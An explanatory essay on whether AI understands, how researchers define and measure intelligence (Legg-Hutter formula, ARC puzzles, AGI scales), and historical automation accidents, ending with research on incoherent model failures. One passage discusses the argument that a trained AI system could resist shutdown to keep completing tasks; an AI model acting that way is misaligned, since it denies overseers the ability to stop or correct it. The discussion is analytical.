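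Both criticisms are sound, but answering bad objections to the thesis doesn't establish it. For that, Cappelen and Dever rely on everyday observations, for instance that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. The people outside Searle's room would report the same observation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* shares Cappelen and Dever's view that traditional theories of mind take human beings too much as the model, but it also says that people's judgements about chatbots reflect the same habit of seeing human qualities in things. If so, such observations are weak evidence.

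Present-day sceptics mostly worry that language models succeed by blending familiar examples and fail when a problem is unlike anything they have seen. This differs from Searle's complaint, and it is subtler than the charge that the models are Block's machine. Millière and Buckner agree that they are not, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited. The evidence for the subtler worry is that rewording a task can make a model's performance collapse. Such results describe particular models at a particular time, and Millière and Buckner warn against reading too much into failures as well as successes. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise argues that AI does not think or reason as people do, and discusses better ways of measuring what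 it can do.

### If no program understands anything

If Searle is right that no program, however capable, understands anything, some arguments about AI and harm fail. A program could not literally hate people or resent its makers. It would make no sense to blame a program for a death, so the blame would have to fall on the people who built or used it. Nobody could wrong a program by frustrating its desires, at least if that requires the program to have real desires.

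On Searle's view, a program does not understand that killing is wrong, and it would refuse to kill only if its rules or training happened to produce a refusal. If he is right, the reassuring argument that people sometimes make, that a truly intelligent machine would refuse to kill because it would see that killing is wrong, also fails.

Most of the other arguments would still hold, because Searle designed his thought experiment so that understanding makes no difference to the output. Suppose someone outside the room asks, in Chinese, for a letter that will trick an elderly woman out of her savings. If the rules are good enough, the man produces a convincing letter. It can still trick her, because she understands it even though he doesn't. His lack of understanding also removes a safeguard, since a Chinese speaker in his place would know what the letter was for and could refuse to write it.

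Simulated intelligence can do real damage when it acts through information, because a simulation can produce the same information as the thing it simulates. Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, but fire does its damage by heat, which a simulation of it lacks. A calculator's sum is a real sum, and Searle himself granted that his adding machine could calculate without understanding numbers. Likewise, someone can carry out an attack plan that a simulation produced, and the string of letters from a protein-design model is the same whether or not the model understands what a protein is.

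Accidents do not depend on understanding either. In 1980, a faulty circuit made American warning screens show missiles that did not exist. Neither the circuit nor the computers around it understood anything.

Even the arguments about agents mostly hold if Searle is right. Goldstein and Levinstein note that much of the discussion of AI safety assumes that systems will have goals, and that obstacles to their having beliefs and desires could complicate it. Searle's conclusion is such an obstacle if having a goal means wanting something as a person does. But a chess program beats people without wanting to win in that sense, and Searle's robot moves its legs without having wishes. The argument that an AI system will resist being switched off because it fears death fails if nothing in the system can fear. Another argument is that training has made the system favour actions that keep it running,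 since it completes more tasks that way. This argument depends only on that tendency, and whether a given system has it is a question about its behaviour.

The complaint that AI systems fail on unfamiliar problems does imply a difference in behaviour. A system that fails whenever circumstances are new would struggle to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it, which makes some dangers smaller. But it would also be more likely to cause an accident, because it might handle routine cases well for years and fail only after its operators had stopped checking its work.

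## How AI researchers define and measure intelligence

AI researchers have mostly defined intelligence by what a system can do or learn to do, setting aside whether it understands. They disagree about which achievements count, so a system that scores well under one definition can score near zero under another.

### Success in every possible environment

The most ambitious definition is mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

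Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter define as any rule, even a random one, for choosing the next action based on the history so far. The environment, μ, responds to each action with observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and payments make up the environment. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good learner will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

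E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

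Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting has odd results for questions about harm, because the environments that matter most to people are not necessarily simple.

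Suppose that a controller runs one chemical plant perfectly and earns nothing anywhere else. If the shortest description of the plant takes 20 bits, its score is

Υ = 2^(−20) × 1 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one millionth. A feeble learner that collects only a tenth of the reward in a single environment of 5 bits scores 0.1 × 2^(−5), or about 0.003, which is more than three thousand times as much. A real plant would take far more than 20 bits to describe, so a real controller would score even less. Yet this controller opens and closes the valves, and nothing in the formula depends on how many people live downwind.

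Legg and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about the chess computer Deep Blue. It excels at chess, but they give it a very low universal intelligence, below that of a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They are also unsure whether humans would score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

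The formula places no condition on how an agent works internally, so a program that understands nothing can still get a high score. The formula does assume that the agent has a goal. Legg and Hutter concede that a system without a goal might be intelligent in the abstract, but they think its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They dismiss such systems too quickly, because people can ask one for a forecast and act on the answer.

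Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used as a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test. They believed that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines couldn't reliably measure their progress.

### Skill and the speed of learning it

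François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs. If two programs play a game equally well, but one practised a hundred times and the other ten million times, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A fair comparison also has to account for what each program's makers built into it, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how much the new tasks differ from those it practised on.

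On this view, Deep Blue had great skill but hardly any intelligence, because its engineers had done the learning for it. The same is true of the plant controller, however well it runs the plant. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's idea, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers helps very little.

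The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was hard for AI systems for about a year. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the secret puzzles, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25 per cent in the 2026 competition, and that four teams passed the organisers' grand prize threshold of 85 per cent.

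ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, a system's score depends on how many actions it needs in a game it has never seen, compared with people playing it for the first time. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every game when the test came out, while the best AI systems scored 0.26 per cent. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

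| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first row comes from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. It nearly doubles Gemini 4 Argon's score without changing the model. The score therefore measures the model and its surrounding software together, and a tester who uses the wrong software can badly underestimate what a model can do.

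OpenAI had the same experience with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did poorly on these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

A low score can also go out of date quickly, as the 0.26 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 did within six months. Such a score shows only what particular models could not do on a particular date, with the software the testers gave them.

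The puzzles may not measure general intelligence. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without any neural network that searches for short rules that fit the grids. It can't read text, but it solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each, a result they compare with the third-best competition score of 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. Accuracy alone also doesn't measure efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

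ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not treat a perfect score on its test as proof of AGI. It uses each version of the test to measure the gap that remains, and it plans a fourth version, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027. ARC Prize publishes each version before machines can pass it, which gives developers a fair chance to prove ARC Prize wrong, even though moving to a harder test after machines pass the old one resembles the AI effect.

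### Breadth compared with people

Other researchers take the range of human abilities as their standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which defines levels of AGI by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

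A system at the lowest level, "Emerging", does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, and the "Expert" and "Virtuoso" levels correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form, and a general system must meet the standard on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while language models from about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI".

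No competent system counts as unintelligent under this scheme. The plant controller could be both superhuman and narrow, because Morris and colleagues report the two scales separately. The scheme's weakness is its scale of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats a system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees instead. Any such scale also needs a list of tasks. *Intelligence*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, suggests that a chess engine beats everyone at roughly 0.01 per cent of cognitive tasks. That figure can only be an illustration, because there is no agreed list of all cognitive tasks.

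In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points. The theory is a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

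| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
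| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new things | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination rarely found in people. These scores are old for this field, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used them. Newer evidence covers only some of the abilities on the list, and the results are still uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, produced a famous proof but scored poorly on puzzles.

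Developers have also found ways around the missing memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built from a freely available language model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The model learns nothing permanent while it plays, but the system records in files which rules it has confirmed and which ideas it has ruled out, and rereads them later. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability rather than such compensating strategies, which is reasonable for comparing machines with human minds. But whether a system keeps a useful fact in its network or in a file matters very little for judging what it could do to people.

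The total also hides weaknesses. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get 90 per cent, even if the zero made it useless for most jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares ways of averaging that penalise low scores more heavily. One such average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score zero.

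The total also doesn't reflect exceptional strengths, because the standard is a well-educated adult and a model gets no extra points for exceeding it. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a later model would score no higher there even if it proved a conjecture that no mathematician could prove. Knowing more about viruses than any virologist wouldn't raise a model's score either. Someone using the total to judge danger would miss these exceptional abilities, which may be what makes a model dangerous. A protein-design model would score close to zero out of 100, because it can't read a story or recognise a voice, and protein design isn't one of the abilities tested.

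### Whether anyone needs a definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think people can do without a precise definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the book's online supplement, they compare intelligence to fire. People made fires long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. Similarly, they argue, developers can build intelligent machines without being able to define intelligence, and the machines can harm people who can't define it either.

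Yudkowsky and Soares treat "intelligence" as a label for something real that nobody yet understands well. They point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, so something about human brains evidently makes a difference. They apply the label to what a system can do, regardless of the process inside it. If a machine did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects would be just as large even if it wasn't truly intelligent by some definition.

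They also avoid the term "AGI". *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* points out that there was no exact day on which computers reached a human level at chess, but they had reached it by the time a computer could easily beat the world champion.

*AI Evaluation* (2014), by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, distinguishes between tasks and abilities. Researchers use a task as an instrument, like a thermometer, to measure an ability. If testers confuse the two, they may take a high score on one task as evidence of an ability that the system doesn't have.

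*Intelligence* argues that judging risk depends on measurement. People can't measure something they can't define, and without measurements they can't track its progress or reliably identify its dangers. The chapter compares this to being told that an object "moved 5", with no unit. Without knowing how fast the object was going, nobody could enforce a speed limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a danger can exist before anyone has defined it. But the comparison with fire doesn't show that people can judge the size of a danger without measuring anything, and Yudkowsky and Soares make rough measurements themselves. They use "smarter-than-human AI" to mean a system that would do better than the most competent people in a fair comparison across many difficult tasks. To apply that definition, someone would have to choose the tasks and compare the results.

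Measuring what AI systems can do doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Builders can test how long a door holds back a fire without a theory of what fire is. Similarly, testers can find out whether a model helps an amateur make a toxin, or how often a controller misreads a pressure gauge, without deciding whether either system is intelligent. *Intelligence* comes close to this position when it recommends that people who work on safety concentrate on capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) objects that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. That is a serious problem for judging how close AGI is, but a much smaller one for judging whether a particular controller is safe.

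### What a low score leaves open

Legg and Hutter's formula makes it possible to calculate how little a low score guarantees. Every term in their sum is zero or more, so no single term can be larger than the total. It follows that, in any environment μ,

V(π, μ) ≤ 2^(K(μ)) × Υ(π).

If a system has a total score of one millionth, the right-hand side limits V to about 0.001 in an environment of 10 bits, so the system must be nearly useless there. In an environment of 20 bits the limit is about 1, which is already the maximum of V, and in one of 30 bits it is about 1,000. A low score therefore rules out competence only in very simple environments. A chemical plant, a power grid or a missile-warning centre takes far more than 20 bits to describe, so the score gives no information about how well the system would do there.

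V also doesn't measure safety. If the plant's owners reward the controller for tonnes of product and ignore leaks, it can earn the maximum reward while it poisons the neighbours. A controller that earns no reward can also poison them by opening the wrong valve. The damage depends on what the system controls and what its actions do, and none of the measures includes either. Even the scheme by Morris and colleagues, which rates narrow systems on their skill, could put AlphaGo and the plant controller in the same category, although the controller can poison people and AlphaGo can at worst lose a game.

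Low generality restricts some kinds of harm. A system that can only adjust valves can't talk an operator out of shutting it down, and it can't look for another plant to damage afterwards. But it can still do all the damage the valves allow. To judge that damage, a safety inspector would ask what the valves hold back and whether an operator could take over in time.

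## Accidents with simple automated systems

A system with no goals and only one skill can still do great harm if people give it more authority than its competence justifies. A chemical-plant controller that opens the wrong valve is one example. This worry is nearly as old as the field of AI. In 1960, two pioneers of computing disagreed about it in the journal *Science*.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

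In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people can in principle understand any machine they build, but worried that they may need much longer to understand what it is doing than it needs to finish doing it. A driver with good brakes may still hit a wall before he can react. Wiener compared operators in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because their nerves don't tell them where their limbs are. An off switch is similarly little use if the operator realizes too late that the machine should be stopped.

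Wiener also worried about machines that do what people asked for when people wanted something else. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener thought learning machines might well come to control the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably kill everyone. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country.

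One of Wiener's examples was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of training. Samuel replied in *Science* in September that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (the passage is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He also wrote that a machine puts out only what people have put in, except in "an infrequent case of malfunctioning".

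Samuel held to this view. Commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an almost paranoid obsession and the fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but this does little to answer Wiener, whose examples of a car and a bottle factory have no will either. Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he made an exception for malfunctions. A malfunction in a missile-warning centre could start a war, even if it were as rare as one that makes a checkers program lose a game.

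In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) discussed fears he had heard at a conference on AI safety, such as a domestic robot that cooks the family pet for dinner or a robot cleaner that comes across a gun. He pointed out that a system needs intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions and cope with surprises. He concluded that the danger is the "infraintelligence" of autonomous systems, and that people might worry about "supersilly robots" before supersmart ones. He added that people should also be wary of truly intelligent autonomous systems in the longer term.

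A system is infraintelligent only relative to the job it is given. A thermostat is less intelligent than a robot cleaner, but it poses little danger because it can only turn the heating on and off. Engineers can therefore remedy infraintelligence by building a more capable system or by giving the existing one less authority. After most of the accidents described below, engineers and regulators reduced the system's authority.

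### What turns an error into a disaster

Every machine makes errors, and most of them cost little. An error is more likely to become a disaster under five conditions:

- The system has authority to act, or people have standing orders to act on its output.
- It works faster than anyone can check it.
- Its parts are tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off the next.
- Many copies are in use, and all have the same fault.
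- There is a store of destructive power at the end of the chain, such as a radiation beam, a full airliner or a nuclear arsenal.

The phrase "tightly coupled" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, leaving no time to stop and think. Universities are loosely coupled, since students miss only an hour of class when a lecturer falls ill. Perrow was most concerned about systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways their designers did not foresee. In such a system, several small failures will eventually combine to cause what he called a "normal accident", meaning one that the design makes inevitable, even if it is rare.

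Perrow warned that safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts and therefore interactions. The American false alarms of June 1980 are an example. The messages that falsely reported missiles were meant only to test the communication lines, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that this test created a new point of failure.

Other researchers think that organisations with enough training, discipline and backup equipment can run such systems safely for a very long time. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. That history contains many alarming incidents but no accidental nuclear war, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

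### False missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. The United States put its missile crews on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape, designed to look realistic, into a NORAD computer. The error came to light because radars detected no missiles and satellites had not confirmed any six minutes into the alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were also fairly calm at the time, which made officials more sceptical.

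The faulty chip behind the June 1980 alerts had already caused false readings on 28 May, when displays at two command posts briefly showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles. Nobody raised the alarm. After the alert of 3 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to their aircraft.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines. But they also reported that on 3 June one airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues, by contrast, that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", since the officers gave weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted.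 By its reconstruction, the incident lasted 33 minutes, and a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive.

The third warning came from a Soviet satellite system, which on 26 September 1983 reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

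None of this software was AI in a modern sense. Only the Soviet error came from interpreting sensor data, the kind of work a vision model might do today, though the Soviet system could do nothing else.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed the problem on poor management and inadequate computers. Four years later, the GAO told Congress that the false events had continued despite repairs.

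### Why automatic retaliation would usually be a mistake

A warning system can be very reliable and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds the alarm. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, that a real attack comes on 1 day in 1,000,000, and that the system detects every real attack. Then the probability that an alarm is real is

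0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

About 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. If the country's missiles launched automatically, the first mistaken war would come after about 1,000 days on average, or less than three years.

Improving one detector helps much less than adding a second, independent one. If engineers cut a detector's false alarms to 1 day in 10,000, it still gives about 100 false alarms for each real attack. If two independent detectors each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, both do so on the same day only once in 1,000,000 days, and an alarm from both is as likely to be real as false. American designers had this in mind when they combined satellites that detect the heat of a launch with radars that track the missile.

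The calculation fails if the two detectors share a cause of error. In 1980, one faulty device sent false data to several command posts, so the alarms at three of them were not independent evidence. Two AI systems trained on the same data might make the same mistake.

The likelihood of an attack before the alarm also matters. If a crisis raised the chance of a real attack to 1 day in 1,000, half the alarms from a single detector would be real. Officers would then have more reason to believe a false alarm and less time to question it.

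Hart and Goldwater reported that American command posts held 78 conferences in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate possible threats to North America. That is roughly one conference every four days, and none of the threats turned out to be an attack.

### AI in nuclear command

Governments keep most details of their nuclear command systems secret, but no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to let an AI system decide on a launch. The Soviet Union came closest to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, a 1980s system designed to strike back if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to take the last step.

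The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control those decisions, and the following month Congress adopted a similar principle in the annual defence act. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. None of these commitments gives other countries a way to check that a government is keeping it.

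The promises mainly concern the decision to launch, but that decision depends on much earlier work by computers. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders to decide but must never decide for them. Using a model to sort sensor data or summarise a situation would be consistent with that, but its output could still mislead the person who decides.

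*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* imagines the 1980 officers reading an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped them if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. The random 2s of 1980 were also easy to recognise as an error, whereas a language model summarising a false reading would probably produce a clear and plausible account, much closer to the convincing data of 1979. To protect against such an error, the officers would still have sensor data that had not passed through the model, if they had enough practice to read it.

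### Accidents that people did not stop in time

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, at least three of them fatal. It could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. At a clinic in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software missed the correction, and the machine fired a strong beam without the target in place. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", an error code that gave the operator almost no information, and she pressed the key to continue.

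The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but it also had separate hardware locks, so the error blew fuses and hurt nobody. The manufacturer left those locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, which was ordinary hand-written code, not AI. It later added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS was a fixed control rule, not AI, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The evening before the first crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used. The Ethiopian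 pilots also switched it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash. Boeing's revised program compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

Financial software works on a shorter timescale. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of American shares. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and rapidly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. At one point the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000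 points during the day, much of it within minutes. The exchange's software stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

This "flash crash" came from the way the trading programs interacted, so it fits Perrow's account better than the story of a genie that takes a wish too literally. No program had a market crash as its objective. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) describes the crash as the perfect execution of programmed objectives, which is a fair description of the selling program. That program followed a simple rule and was not AI, though some of the high-speed traders may have used statistical learning.

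Two years later the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician installing new software had missed one of the firm's eight servers. The signal that activated the new program on the other seven activated a disused one on the eighth. The old program no longer had a working check on how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which caused them to run the old program too. None of the software involved was AI. The firm's employees had the authority to stop the trading, but like Wiener's operators they did not know what the machine was doing.

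Systems that learn from data can fail in similar ways. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, the software discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. The safety driver was looking away from the road.

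The 737 MAX crashes came more than four months apart, so regulators had time to learn from the first, although they did not learn enough. If a fault affects every copy of a system at once, they have no such time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes and most of the damage was temporary, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

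### Whether capable models fail in the same way

Old control software usually repeats the same error in the same circumstances. Language models are less predictable, and it is unclear how they will fail as they become more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether a model that does something unintended is consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or is inconsistent.

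They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and close to 1 if its failures are mostly random.

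The programming test contained 500 tasks, each with a set of small checks that the model's code could pass or fail. Suppose a task has two checks. If the code always passes one and always fails the other, it fails half the checks with no variation, so its incoherence is 0. If it passes each check in half of the runs, it still fails half the checks on average, but its incoherence is 0.5.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be because models spend longer on harder questions, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

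Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, the networks' ability to head for the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

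Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their plain-language summary gives the example of a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They added that a model could still consistently pursue a bad goal if its developers had trained it towards one.

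The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a writer called RobertM, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs can count as highly incoherent if its few errors are random. The arithmetic supports this objection. If a model's code passes a single check in a fraction m of runs, its error is 1 − m and its variance is m(1 − m), so its incoherence is

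m(1 − m) / (1 − m) = m.

On one check, then, incoherence is just the success rate, and a model can become more "incoherent" by getting better. This does not explain the result from comparing long and short attempts, where accuracy hardly changed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this result may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

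One of the researchers replied to RobertM that random errors are still preferable because an unintended goal would then not persist from one run to the next. The team revised its summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. The finding about long tasks is better supported, but the models date from 2025, and results on tests with known right answers are weak evidence about far more capable systems.

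*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found another reason that long tasks are fragile. When AI agents worked on tasks of 20 to 200 steps, one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Programming agents often recovered because their tools reported failures. Agents that operated a computer through its screen tended to notice the error but fail to recover.

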